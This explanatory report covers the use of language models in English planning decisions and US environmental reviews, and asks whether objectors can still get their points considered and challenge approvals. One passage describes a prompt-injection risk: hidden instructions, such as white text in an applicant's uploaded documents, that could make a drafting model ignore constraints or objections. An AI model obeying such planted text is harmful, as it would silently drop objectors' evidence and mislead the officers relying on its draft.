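# Language models in planning and environmental approvals, and the public's power to challenge them

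## What makes a planning or environmental approval open to challenge?

Planning approval is a public authority's permission to build on land or change its use. Larger projects, such as roads, mines and power lines, need environmental approval, which the authority grants after studying how they would affect the surrounding air, water, land and wildlife. Both kinds of approval affect people who live nearby, so most democracies let them comment before the authority decides and, within limits, challenge the decision afterwards.

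Authorities now use language models to summarise public comments, check applications against policy, draft reports and, in some places, recommend a decision. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that responds to instructions by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. It can reduce two hundred letters to a page in about a minute. Its writing is just as fluent when it is wrong, and nothing in the text shows when it has left a point out.

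A language model might weaken, or conceivably strengthen, contestability, which is the practical ability of an affected person to have an objection considered, learn the reasons for a decision, and get a faulty decision changed. The ability must be practical because a right protects very few people if using it requires a document they can't see or a lawsuit most people can't afford.

### From application to decision

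Suppose a woman in an English town lives next to a house whose owners want to build a two-storey side extension facing her only kitchen window. She writes to the council that the new wall would block the window, and attaches a photograph taken from the sink and a measurement of 2.1 metres from the glass to the line of the new wall. The applicants' drawings stop at the boundary, as householders' drawings often do, so they do not show her window. Unless someone from the council visits, her letter will be the only evidence of the window in the file.

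The owners applied by sending their drawings, forms and fee to the council, which is the local planning authority. The council then had to publicise the application. For a house extension, it writes to the adjoining neighbours or puts up a notice at the site, and people have 21 days to reply. Written comments are called submissions, and those against the project are objections.

An officer, a public employee who assesses applications, reads the drawings and submissions, often visits the site, and compares the proposal with the development plan, the council's adopted policies for its area. The officer then writes the officer's report, which sets out the proposal, the submissions, the relevant policies and a recommendation. For a small extension, a senior colleague commonly signs off the recommendation, which makes it the decision, and the council issues a notice, normally within eight weeks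 of the application. This is called a delegated decision because no councillor votes on it. Some larger applications go instead to a planning committee of elected councillors, who read the same report, may hear short speeches from both sides, and vote.

Planning officers were summarising objections long before they had language models. An officer's report can reduce a two-page letter and a photograph to "concerns about loss of light", next to a count of the letters. The short phrase does no harm if the officer has already visited the affected kitchen, but it hides a failure if the officer was hurried and never opened the attachment. A fair assessment of a model has to compare it with this existing practice, rather than with an imaginary council that weighs every line of every letter.

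Larger projects also need an environmental study. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Projects with significant effects need the most detailed kind of study, an environmental impact statement (EIS). Traditionally, the agency announces the study, publishes a draft, takes comments, publishes a final version that responds to them, and signs a record of decision that gives its reasons. Since 2025, several agencies have made parts of the comment stage optional. In Britain and the European Union, the developer usually prepares the study, and the authority must examine it and consult the public on it before deciding.

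### What the authority owes an objector

An English council must follow its development plan unless "material considerations" justify departing from it. A material consideration is any planning matter relevant to the decision, such as loss of light to a neighbour's room. The loss of a pleasant view or a fall in the price of the house next door generally does not count. The council must take every material consideration into account, but it decides how much weight to give each one. A court will intervene if the council ignored one, but not because the judge would have weighed them differently.

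The neighbour's attachments matter because of how officers test for light. Many councils draw a line on the plan at 45 degrees from the affected window, and treat an extension that crosses it as a likely cause of harm. Nobody can draw the line without knowing the window's position and its distance from the wall. Some councils also give less protection to a small kitchen than to a room where people sit and eat, so the photograph may determine whether her objection carries much weight.

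Besides this duty to weigh, judges have set a standard for how an authority must consult the public. The UK Supreme Court's summary of its 2014 judgment in *Moseley v Haringey* lists four requirements of a fair consultation, known as the Gunning principles after the 1985 case in which they first appeared. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond. It must allow them adequate time. And it must "conscientiously" take the product of the consultation into account when it makes its final decision. The judge in *Gunning* accepted these requirements from a barrister's submission, and the Court of Appeal later endorsed them. In *Moseley*, the Supreme Court doubted that anyone could reject or improve on any of the four, according to the extract published by the legal charity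 LAG, *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* (2014).

Haringey, a London borough, consulted residents on a new council tax support scheme after central government stopped covering the full cost. It told them about its preferred scheme but left out the other ways of meeting the shortfall. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Haringey Council Tax Benefit consultation unlawful, Supreme Court rules* (2014), the justices held the consultation unlawful but declined to order a new one because that would have been disproportionate, so the scheme stayed. The fault lay in what the council told the public, not in how it read the replies. The case, *Moseley*, is good authority for the duty of conscientious consideration, but it gives little guidance on how an objector could prove a breach of that duty.

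These cases concerned schools, care homes and benefits. For a single planning application, the procedural rules already require the council to take into account any submission that arrives in time, and the Gunning principles help to explain what a fair reading involves. The word "conscientiously" is difficult to apply because it describes a person's effort and openness. An officer who only counts the letters and files them has plainly fallen short, but the principles, which date from 1985, do not settle whether the same is true of an officer who reads only a machine's summary of them.

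American federal law imposes a duty that is easier to check. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes its proposed rule, invites comments, and explains its final choice. The US Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the agency must consider and respond to significant comments. A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point that would call the proposal into question were it true. For more than forty years, federal regulations under NEPA similarly required agencies to respond in the final EIS to substantive comments on the draft. English councils have no such duty to answer objectors in writing. An American agency's failure to respond is therefore evidence against it, but an English officer may leave a point out of a report after considering it and finding it weak. These federal duties don't cover house extensions in the US, which fall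 under state and local zoning rules.

Beyond that, whether an approval is open to challenge depends largely on the reasons given for it. *Technological Due Process*, Citron's 2008 article on computers in American public administration, explains that US courts judge an agency on its administrative record, meaning the documents it had before it when it decided. They will not accept a justification that officials put together after someone has sued. If an objection is missing from the record, or the agency's reasons do not address it, the agency cannot easily fix the gap later.

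In England, a council must give reasons when it refuses planning permission, but it has no general statutory duty to explain a grant to the people who objected. Regulations made in 2014 do require an officer who grants permission under delegated powers to record the decision and the reasons for it in writing. In 2017 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a large development near Dover, that fairness can sometimes require a committee to explain a grant as well. The officer's report usually meets these duties, so a language model that drafts the report is also drafting the reasons an objector will later read.

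Environmental decisions in Europe are also covered by the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on access to environmental information, public participation and access to justice. Britain, Ireland and the European Union are parties to it; the United States is not. For projects with significant environmental effects, the authority must take "due account" of the outcome of public participation and publish its decision with reasons, and the public concerned must be able to challenge the decision before a court or another independent body. The authority doesn't have to do what the public asked, but a decision that shows no trace of what the public said is hard to defend. The treaty's participation rules are meant for large projects such as power stations and motorways, so the neighbour with the kitchen window cannot rely on them.

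### Who can appeal

In England, the ways to challenge a decision depend on who lost. If the council refuses the extension, the owners can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national body, where an inspector reconsiders the whole question and may grant permission. If the council approves it, the neighbour cannot appeal. She can complain to an ombudsman, who may criticise the council but cannot cancel the permission. Her other option is judicial review, in which a court checks whether the decision was made lawfully, not whether it was the best one. She must bring the claim within six weeks, needs a judge's approval to proceed, and may have to pay many thousands of pounds. If she wins, the court usually quashes the permission and the council decides again. It may well approve the same extension with better reasons.

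Because of this asymmetry, a mistake that hurts an objector in England is harder to correct than one that hurts an applicant. If a draft report overstates the harm to a neighbour and the council refuses, an inspector can correct the mistake by looking at the plans. If the draft leaves out the neighbour's measurement and the council approves, nobody will look at the plans again unless she can frame the omission as a legal error and pay to argue it.

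In England, a neighbour's letter to the council serves mainly as evidence that the council knew about an issue. In Ireland and the United States, commenting also affects a person's ability to challenge the decision later. An Irish resident who made a submission to the local council in time can normally appeal its decision to An Coimisiún Pleanála, the national planning commission, which considers the application afresh. In the United States, a challenge to an environmental impact statement goes to a federal court, which normally judges the agency on its administrative record. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that objectors who had never raised a point with the agency had lost the chance to rely on it in court.

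### Who decides in England since 31 October 2026

Until this autumn, each English council chose which applications its officers would decide and which would go to committee. Many sent a disputed application to committee if a local councillor "called it in" or if objections passed a certain number. The UK Government's *Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England) Regulations* (2026), in force since 31 October, replaced those arrangements with a single National Scheme of Delegation.

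The scheme sorts applications into two schedules. An officer must decide everything in Schedule 1, which includes house extensions, minor commercial schemes, developments of one to nine homes on less than half a hectare, changes that the council considers non-material, and the approval of details under planning conditions. Schedule 2 holds the larger or more sensitive cases, including bigger developments, listed buildings and protected trees. An officer decides these too, unless the council's nominated councillor and nominated officer both agree to refer the case to committee. They may do so only if they think the case raises an issue of economic, social or environmental significance to the area, or a significant planning matter.

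As an exception, the nominated pair may send an application of any size to committee if the council, a councillor or an officer has an interest in it. The Regulations also cap committees at 13 members and forbid a council to limit an officer's discretion over how to determine a case that the scheme gives to officers.

The scheme can affect only a small share of applications, but these tend to be the ones people object to. The housing ministry's *Explanatory Memorandum* (MHCLG, 2026) reports that officers made 96% of decisions in the second quarter of 2024, up from 75% in 2000. On those figures, the scheme can change who decides a few applications in a hundred at most. But committees had mostly been hearing the largest and most controversial cases, and the small applications that reached them often did so because neighbours objected.

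The ministry wants faster decisions, consistency between councils, and more use of professional planners. It will also watch for a drop in how often committees overturn officers' recommendations. The ministry takes such a drop to mean fewer costly appeals, but objectors may see it as the loss of another chance to win their case.

The government consulted on the draft rules in the spring. UK Government's *Planning committee reform* (2026) records 611 responses, 333 of them from individuals, many of whom opposed any national scheme because they feared a loss of local democratic oversight. Many respondents wanted councillors to keep some power to ask for a committee hearing, but the final Regulations contain no such power. They do require the minister to publish a review by 31 October 2028. Eichler's *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns* (2026), published the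 day before the rules took effect, reports that the Local Government Association, which represents councils, wants that review a year sooner because it fears the rules could weaken local democracy. County Durham had already put the new rules into practice by 4 November, according to Bailie's *Changes to planning and highway committees* (2026).

When the nominated pair consider a case for referral, the council must record and publish the outcome and the reasons, and report them regularly to the committee. But the government has confirmed that councils need not consider every Schedule 2 application for referral, and there will be no reasons to publish for those that nobody considered.

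A house extension is in Schedule 1, so an officer will decide the application. No councillor can bring it before a committee, so the neighbour will not get three minutes at a public meeting to show the photograph. Anything she wants the council to know has to reach the officer through the file. Under the Regulations, "an officer" determines the application, which on any ordinary reading rules out a decision by software alone. But the Regulations have no provision on the tools the officer may use, which leaves open how much of the reading and drafting software may do first.

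### Four conditions

Lawyers studied a version of this problem well before language models. Citron examined the systems that American states had bought to run welfare benefits. Programmers had changed legal rules, mostly by accident, while translating them into code. Colorado's system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and an error in it imposed unlawful income limits on breast cancer patients. Hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. Some systems kept no audit trail, so neither the claimant nor a court could find out which facts and which rule had produced the result.

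Her remedies apply to the people who build and run such systems. She argues that agencies should test the software against hard cases before launch and after every change of policy, publish the code, and keep an audit trail for each decision. They should also train hearing officers about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine failed to flag. Officers should have to explain in detail how far they relied on the software's output. She writes that such quality control can "partially replace" the adversarial contest that automation has made ineffective.

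Part of Citron's argument is out of date. She thought computers should not make decisions that need discretion, because software fixes the outcome for each set of facts in advance. Whether an extension does unacceptable harm to a neighbour's living conditions is such a decision, but a language model will write a paragraph weighing the harm on request without following a fixed rule, so the practical obstacle she relied on is gone. Her audit trail also needs rethinking. A council can keep the instructions, the documents and the draft, but it cannot log the rule the model applied, since there may not be one. Her point that courts need a record made at the time still holds.

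In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that American proposals for governing AI concentrate on controlling systems in advance. They argue that affected individuals should also have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. Their argument covers both public and private decisions, including loans and university admissions. They classify possible rights along two axes. The first runs from rules, which fix the details in advance, to standards, which leave an interpreter to work them out in each case. The second runs from procedural rights to substantive rights, meaning grounds on which the challenger ought to win. Under this classification, an objector in England has a procedural rule (21 days to write in), a procedural standard (conscientious consideration) and almost no substantive rights.

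The two positions are compatible, and Kaminski and Urban present theirs as an addition to systemic control. Citron relies chiefly on institutions that test and document to catch mistakes, while Kaminski and Urban also want the affected person to have the means to catch them. Planning seems to need both. A test on a thousand past applications might show that a summarising tool usually keeps measurements, but that would not help the woman whose measurement it dropped. She can compare the report with her own letter, but she cannot know whether the same thing has happened to four hundred other people.

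English law gives planning decisions to an officer or a committee, so the question is what those people must do. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, rejects a general right to a human decision and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. That may be the better view for large numbers of similar cases in which someone can later measure accuracy. It fits planning less well, because no later event shows whether an approval was correct. After an extension has gone up and made a kitchen darker, people still disagree about whether the harm was acceptable. *Challenging the Machine*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, defines contestability in American government as a person's right to know why the government is making a decision and an opportunity to challenge it. It says the Constitution requires this across a wide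 range of decisions about individuals.

Put together, the duties, the rights of appeal and this scholarship yield four conditions. An approval is open to challenge when all of them hold in practice:

1. The objection reaches the decision-maker. The officer learns that this is the kitchen's only window, sees the photograph and reads the figure of 2.1 metres.
2. Someone with authority considers it. A person who has the power to refuse the extension, or to ask for a smaller one, weighs the loss of light and could change course because of it.
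3. The objector can inspect the reasons and the record. She can read why the council approved the extension, and can set the report beside her own letter.
4. Another body can overturn the result. For her this is a court, on legal grounds only; for the owners, had they lost, it would have been an inspector with the whole case open.

A failure early in this list can be hard to detect at later stages. If the measurement is lost before the officer opens the file, the officer can weigh everything in it in good faith and still write that the extension would cause no material loss of light. A judge who reads only the report will see nothing wrong with those reasons. Someone has to compare the report with the original letter to find the omission. In most cases only the neighbour has any motive to do that, and she has six weeks to bring a challenge.

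## How does a model come to recommend granting or refusing permission?

Fifteen English councils are testing, or will soon start testing, PlanAssist, software that takes in a planning application, drafts the officer's report and recommends a decision. It handles householder applications, which seek permission to extend or alter a single home. The government called the tool Augmented Planning Decisions until October 2026. Google Cloud holds the contract and built it with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Faculty, a British AI company.

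Other products in English planning departments do much less. A language model can do five tasks there, which are worth separating because an officer can check some in a minute and others only by redoing the work.

| Task | What the model produces | How an officer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Data taken from a document, such as the boundary of a conservation area on an old map | Look at the map |
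| Summarise | A shorter version of a text, such as one paragraph for twenty letters | Read the letters |
| Check | A finding that the proposal meets or breaches a policy | Read the policy and apply it to the drawings |
| Draft | Paragraphs of the officer's report | Test each statement against the file, then search the file for anything the draft left out |
| Recommend | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal | Weigh the case afresh |

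The government's other new planning tool, Extract, does only the first task. Councils keep decades of planning rules on paper, in scanned files and on microfiche. The government's Incubator for AI developed Extract to turn these into usable map data. According to the Incubator's page *Building better planning*, the tool takes about two minutes to pull out the key information and went live for every English council on 4 June 2026. The first national datasets will cover conservation areas, protected trees and Article 4 directions, which withdraw a householder's right to make certain changes without applying. *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, a June 2026 UK government press release, gives the expected saving for an average council as about 255 hours of manual work, out of more than 500.

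Extract does not assess applications, but if it misplaces the edge of a conservation area, any tool that uses the data will test the wrong houses against conservation policy. The architects' practice Urbanist Architecture warns in *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) that a missing entry in a dataset does not prove that no restriction exists. Anyone who suspects a mistake can check the new data against the old map.

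### What PlanAssist does with an application

The fullest accounts of PlanAssist date from June 2026. That month the housing ministry warned, in *Using AI to support planning decisions* (MHCLG Digital, 2026), that the design might change significantly during testing. Maltby and Leow (2026), both directors at Faculty, describe in *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system* a team of "AI agents" that works in the background for each officer. An agent is a language model with instructions for one job, access to certain documents, and permission to take several steps without a person prompting each one. The underlying model is Google's Gemini. *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), a post on Google DeepMind's blog, gives more detail about the drafting.

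The process starts with validation, a check that the owners have sent the right forms, drawings and fee. The agents check the details, compare them with local maps and highlight gaps in the data. Nobody has objected yet, because the council invites comments only once it has a valid application. Validation could still help the neighbour by revealing that the owners' drawings leave out her house. Whether PlanAssist would flag that depends on what its designers count as a gap, since a householder's drawings can be valid without showing the house next door.

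The owners' documents also go straight into the model, which makes cheating possible. Urbanist Architecture points out that an uploaded document could contain hidden instructions, and that a model that followed them might ignore certain constraints or objections. White text on a white page might be enough to hide the instructions.

PlanAssist also gathers the constraints on the site, such as a conservation area or a protected tree, and the policies that apply, from the neighbourhood plan up to the National Planning Policy Framework, central government's planning policy for England. Software may well do this better than a tired officer. Larter and Thacker write that officers spend hours cross-referencing policy documents, old files and PDFs. A search covering all of them could bring up the council's 45-degree test for light every time it applies. But no map of constraints shows the neighbour's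 kitchen window, so the tool could find the test and still lack the fact needed to apply it.

That fact is in her letter. PlanAssist summarises comments from neighbours and from consultees, which are bodies such as the highway authority that a council asks for advice. Larter and Thacker describe a review of individual letters to identify "key objections or precedents". This is the first step at which her objection could be lost or change meaning. "Key" implies selection, and a model may keep "loss of light", which could equally describe a landing window, and omit the 2.1 metres. Neither the Faculty account nor the DeepMind one mentions attachments such as her photograph.

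The national scheme of delegation gives councils less room to refer a case to committee because of the number of objections, as the law firm Stephens Scown explains in *National Scheme of Delegation*. Forty letters objecting to an extension no longer get it a public hearing, so their effect depends on what the officer learns from them.

The officer next gets a step-by-step analysis of whether the application complies with national, regional and local policies, with citations to verify. Some policies work as rules. Once the window's position is known, for example, the 45-degree line either crosses the extension or it doesn't. Others, such as a policy against unacceptable harm to neighbours' living conditions, require judgement. A finding of "complies" looks the same whether it rests on a measurement or a judgement.

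The input to this check matters a great deal to an objector, but the June accounts don't make clear whether the agent works from the original letters or the summary. If it works from the letters, it can apply the 45-degree test with her measurement, which a hurried officer might never have done. If it works from the summary, it has only the phrase "loss of light" and drawings that show no window. It may then report the missing information, or it may write a smooth paragraph finding no material harm. If it does the latter, the summary's omission carries over into the analysis, and the officer sees a policy, a citation and a conclusion that agree with one another.

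PlanAssist then drafts the report, including the reasons and any proposed conditions. An objection that earlier steps kept can still change at this stage, because the report has to answer objections as well as list them. For example, "The wall would block the only window in my kitchen" can become "the neighbour raises concerns about light, but the separation distance is acceptable". If the officer leaves that sentence in the report, they adopt it as the council's reason.

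Finally, the tool recommends that the officer accept the application, accept it with conditions, or decline it. Conditions solve many small problems, for instance by requiring frosted glass in a side window, but they cannot normally make the extension substantially smaller, because the owners have not applied for that. In cases like the neighbour's, officers often ask the applicants for amended drawings. This may be the best result she can hope for, but it is not among the three outcomes Maltby and Leow list. The officer can still ask for a smaller extension, but a draft that recommends approval gives the officer no reason to do so.

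### What the officer can open and change

Officers can click into each analysis to see the information behind it. They can edit the recommendation and its reasoning, and approve or reject the application whatever the tool recommends. Larter and Thacker write that officers review every line the tool generates, and that the prototype records its work at each step to leave an audit trail.

These controls work well against false statements but much less well against omissions. If the draft misquotes a policy, the citation takes the officer to the real text. But the links run from statements in the draft to their sources, so an officer can follow every link and still miss a fact that the draft leaves out. An officer can also review every line of the draft without reading every letter. Urbanist Architecture makes a similar point about constraints, warning that a report may look "reassuringly complete"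 if the assessment never mentions one. The practice advises officers to compare the assessment with the source records and investigate whatever is missing. An officer who did that in every case would be rereading the letters, and would lose some of the time the tool had saved.

### From tender to fifteen councils

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran the procurement competition for the housing ministry. It opened in November 2025 under powers in the Procurement Act 2023 that let officials judge live demonstrations as well as paperwork. Bidders had two weeks to build a working prototype, unpaid, and planners helped assess the results. The specification in *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions*, a notice on the government's Find Tender website, covers research and report writing, but also identifying material considerations, assessing compliance and evaluating the planning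 balance, which is the final weighing of a proposal's benefits against its harms.

Reports give two prices for this contract, one with value added tax and one without. The award notice on Find a Tender records a decision on 5 February 2026 to award it to Google Cloud EMEA Limited for £6,906,513 without tax, or £8,287,815.60 with it. The June press release rounded the larger figure down to £8.2 million, which is easy to confuse with the £8.33 million estimate in the earlier tender notice on Find a Tender. That estimate excluded tax, and the price without tax was about 17% below it. The tender notice gave an expected end date of May 2028, with a possible extension to May 2029.

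The notices also list the Planning Inspectorate, alongside the 317 local planning authorities, among the bodies that may use the software during the contract. If the Inspectorate adopted the same tool that had helped a council draft a refusal, the owners' appeal would be less independent of the original decision. In June its interim chief executive said the Inspectorate was following the work closely, and that its own guidance on AI supports human control and oversight.

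Testing of PlanAssist began in May 2026 in Barnet, Camden and Dorset. All three had volunteered, and the ministry chose them because their areas and computer systems differ. MHCLG Digital planned to decide at the end of the summer whether to add nine more councils. In October the government named twelve: Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. According to Urbanist Architecture, they will join in three groups during a twelve-month trial on live applications, and the government aims to make PlanAssist available to every English council by the end of 2027. Councils will not have to use it.

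That timetable is tight. If the trial began with the announcement on 31 October 2026, it will end two months before the target date, and a group that joins late will have used the tool for less than a year by then. Five of the fifteen councils are London boroughs, and in November a committee of the elected London Assembly said it would continue investigating the use of AI in planning (London Assembly, *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs*, 2026).

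### What the 58% measures

The headline result so far comes from *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), which reports that PlanAssist reduces householder assessment times by "up to 58%". Urbanist Architecture found two other versions of this claim. The government reports a 58% cut in the time spent on key planning tasks, and Google describes a cut in the average officer time spent on householder assessment. "Up to" usually marks the top of a range, not an average. Both "up to" and "average" could be accurate if, say, 58% was the average at the council that saved most, so it is unsafe to assume that a typical officer saves that much.

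The figure comes from the government that bought the tool and a company that helped to build it. A large saving is still plausible, because the work consists of finding policies and copying them out. But the figure's value depends on how many applications it covers, who timed the officers, and whether the time includes checking and correcting the draft. Urbanist Architecture explains the figure to prospective applicants without giving the number of cases or a rate of agreement, overruling or error. It does caution that any estimate of the time saved has to allow for checking, corrections, and work that moves elsewhere in the process.

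The gain in the trial also depends on what officers were using before. *Building better planning* attributes a 45% cut in overall processing time to modern digital planning software, the kind that can use Extract's data. If officers in the trial moved to PlanAssist from old systems and scanned PDFs, some of the gain may come from having the documents in order. A council could get that part of the benefit without asking a model to summarise an objection or recommend a decision.

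A time saving also doesn't show whether the decisions were any good. To show that, the government would need to publish how often officers changed a recommendation and why, preferably alongside what other officers recommended on the same files without the tool. Agreement alone would be hard to interpret, because an officer who accepts 95 drafts in 100 may have an excellent tool or may have stopped checking.

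Halving the hours an officer works on an application also does not halve the weeks the applicant waits, because the file spends much of that time awaiting validation, a consultee's reply, revised drawings or a colleague's sign-off. The legal period for deciding a householder application remains eight weeks, unless the council and the applicant agree in writing to a longer one. The government aims to cut the average case to four weeks.

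Neighbours have 21 days to comment, which leaves the officer at most a week of a four-week timetable. Officers would find that deadline hard to meet unless much of the assessment was ready before comments closed. A letter that came on day 20 would then arrive when a draft already recommended approval. Software can repeat its checks in minutes, while a person with a nearly finished report may be reluctant to start again, but someone has to make sure the checks are run again with the late letter included.

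The ministry's long-term goal goes further, to what MHCLG Digital calls "near instant processing for routine decisions". A council cannot decide an application almost instantly and give the neighbours three weeks to comment. Either the phrase covers only the work after the comment period, or the goal would eventually require shortening that period.

### A narrower design in Milton Keynes

From October to December 2025, Milton Keynes City Council tried a different kind of tool, a commercial platform called Valon. It checks whether applications are complete, summarises comments and searches for earlier decisions on similar proposals, using documents taken directly from the council's public planning register. Officers judge whether an application is acceptable. The Local Government Association's case study, *Milton Keynes City Council and Valon*, presents the platform as a way to bring relevant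 information to officers and does not describe it recommending whether to grant or refuse permission.

The council measured the pilot with timesheets and data from the register. The time from receiving an application to validating it fell from 15.8 days to 7.6, and the time from validation to decision fell from 53.1 days to 43.2. City AM's *Councils turn to AI to boost housebuilding* gives an average saving of about eight days, which matches the fall in validation time. Unlike the 58%, the two times measure what applicants experience. But they compare one period with another, so a change in staffing or in the mix of applications could account for some of the improvement, especially in the second stage, where Valon does less of the work.

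The council also calculated that it could redirect about 1,360 officer hours a year to other casework. It assumed an 80% saving in validation time, the top of the 60–80% range that officers reported. At 60%, the figure would be about 1,020 hours.

Most of Valon's work takes place before any neighbour has written in, so it puts objections at less risk than PlanAssist does. Its comment summaries carry the same risk, however, and the case study contains nothing about their accuracy. At first, the council also asked officers not to submit documents containing sensitive personal information. This was a sensible precaution, but objectors often include such details to explain why a project would harm them, for instance that they are ill and spend all day in the affected room. If officers kept those letters out of the tool, its summaries would omit them.

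Officers chose to keep using Valon after the pilot. The council bought a one-year licence and eventually wants all its planning officers to have the tool. Other councils are trying similar products. *The planning technology projects changing the planning system* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) reports that Leeds has piloted Xylo Core, which helps officers validate and process applications, and City AM reports pilots in Enfield and Wandsworth.

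### The government's case

Ministers answer concerns about PlanAssist by saying that a person still decides. According to the June press release, a qualified planning officer will review and approve every assessment before any decision. MHCLG Digital adds that officers will still balance competing considerations, apply their knowledge of the local context and weigh the effect on people's homes. The tool takes over finding documents and cross-referencing policies, which gives officers more time for complex applications, site visits and conversations with residents. Some planners who tested it told the ministry that it made their jobs more satisfying.

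This is a good argument if the comparison is with current practice, because hurried officers already shorten letters to a phrase without a model's help. The most useful thing the officer could do for the neighbour is to visit, and an officer who has not spent the morning searching through PDFs is more likely to have time.

The ministry's description of who does the weighing is harder to reconcile with what it ordered. The tender asked for software that evaluates the planning balance, and no tool can recommend refusal without some assessment of how the harms compare with the benefits. Officers may well weigh everything again, but they do so after seeing a completed assessment. Experiments, rather than a promise about final responsibility, are needed to establish whether people judge independently in that position.

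The time saved is also uncertain. Householder applications make up nearly 70% of all planning applications, but MHCLG Digital gives about 70% as their share of an officer's workload. Those are different measures, because a loft conversion takes far less work than a housing estate. If householder cases filled 70% of officers' time, cutting that time by 58% would free about two-fifths of the working week. If they filled 30%, it would free about a sixth. The June announcements set no conditions on how councils use these hours. A council short of money could leave posts empty or give each officer more cases, leaving officers no more time for site visits.

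The plan also assumes that officials can tell in advance which cases are straightforward. A house extension counts as routine because of the type of application, and most extensions probably are. The neighbour's objection makes this one difficult, but an officer who uses the summary to decide which files need a closer look will treat it as routine if the summary leaves out the window.

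## How are models used in environmental impact review?

An American environmental impact statement runs to hundreds of pages, compared with a few for an officer's report on a house extension. In August 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, released the *National Environmental Policy Act Text Corpus (NEPATEC3.0)*, a public collection of federal environmental reviews. The 12,555 projects in it that needed an impact statement average about 600 pages each. Because there is so much text to find, write and check, American agencies have mainly used models for research, drafting and sorting comments.

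Most projects get much less study. A categorical exclusion exempts a type of action that, in the agency's judgement, does not normally have significant effects. Exclusions cover 56% of the projects in the collection and average about six pages of paperwork per project. An environmental assessment falls between an exclusion and a full impact statement. Agencies use this shorter study to find out whether a project needs the full statement.

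People who object to these projects, like the neighbour with the kitchen window, may know something the agency doesn't. Suppose a company wants to dig a mine on federal land above a ranch. The rancher's cattle depend on a spring that still runs in August, when the creek is dry. No federal map shows the spring, and the mine's pumps could drain it. Unless a surveyor walks across her land, the agency will learn of the spring only from her.

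### The push for faster permits

In his memorandum *Updating Permitting Technology for the 21st Century*, signed on 15 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to make "maximum use" of technology in environmental review and permitting. The memorandum lists ten aims. Several would help anyone who wants to follow or challenge a decision, such as ending paper files and keeping information that a court might need readily available. Most of the others concern speed, including faster processing "with little to no impact on quality of review", and none of the ten mentions public comment.

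The memorandum does not mention artificial intelligence either, but it gave the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, 45 days to write an action plan, and that plan introduced AI. CEQ's *Minimum Functional Requirements and Implementation Paths*, the part of the plan that sets out what agencies must build, describes ten capabilities. Many are ordinary software improvements, such as shared data formats, better maps and case tracking. But the plan also calls for tools that help staff decide whether a project qualifies for a categorical exclusion, and that could suggest changes so that it would qualify. The plan envisages a single central service to handle public comments from submission to response, with AI support where appropriate and lawful. Software would also assemble the administrative record.

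The requirement that agencies publish the criteria their screening tools apply is meant to help developers choose better sites. Objectors could also use the criteria to argue that a tool had put a project in the wrong category, so the requirement could help them more than its drafters seem to have intended.

The administration's main argument is that reviews take too long. The White House's *Council on Environmental Quality will issue a Permitting Technology Action Plan* (2025) promises faster reviews, more predictable schedules and an end to "unnecessary delays holding back the growth of the American economy". The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had already sent Congress a report in July 2024, under President Biden, on using digital tools to speed up reviews and make them easier for the public to follow, according to its *CEQ Releases Recommendations on Digital Tools to Modernize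 Environmental Reviews* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Agency Officials Praise Trump Bid to Add AI to Permit Process* (2025) found that former officials of both parties supported the new memorandum, though questions remained about whether documents produced with AI would stand up in court.

Better search could also help objectors. A hydrologist who can find an earlier study of the same aquifer in minutes may write a better review and learn that a similar mine once dried up a similar spring.

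Agencies have started to act on the plan. Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes an Interior Department order that envisions more use of AI in the department's decisions, with safeguards such as a "human in the loop". The Department of Energy, the Federal Permitting Council and the Air Force have invested in related technology. Minnesota has a project to streamline environmental permits with AI, and California has one for permits to rebuild after the Los Angeles fires. The state projects matter because much American permitting takes place under state law, where NEPA does not apply.

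### PermitAI and its collection of past reviews

The most developed federal effort is PermitAI, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs with Department of Energy funding. It began as a pilot to bring together the department's NEPA records, which agencies had kept in separate systems and formats that software could not easily read. The laboratory's *PermitAI Ushers in a New Era for Faster, Better Federal Permitting* (2025) announced NEPATEC 2.0, a collection of about 120,000 documents from 60,000 projects and more than 60 agencies. The laboratory's version history lists 143,886 files for that release, probably a higher count because one document can consist of several files. Version 3.0 has 188,330 files from 81,347 projects and adds maps and other images.

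By August 2025, more than 200 federal reviewers were testing SearchNEPA, a tool that lets them query the collection in plain language. The laboratory was still developing CommentNEPA, for public comments, and EngageNEPA. It says it now also wants to build search functions to help companies and the public prepare documents for permits.

Anyone who gives contact details can download the collection. *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), from the environmental organisation Clean Air Task Force, used version 2.0 to study reviews of energy projects. Nearly 21,000 of the documents concerned low-carbon technologies and nearly 11,000 concerned fossil fuels. An objector's lawyer could use the collection to see how an agency had treated springs near other mines. However, the fields that the laboratory lists for each document do not include whether a court later found the review unlawful, so a search tool could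 offer a reviewer a defective analysis as a model. The laboratory's researchers have begun to match court cases to the projects.

Slides for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Accelerating Environmental Permitting Through AI-driven Data Enrichment* claim efficiency gains of "up to 50%" for federal NEPA experts. This figure, like PlanAssist's 58%, may be the best case.

### NEPAQuAD, a 2024 starting point

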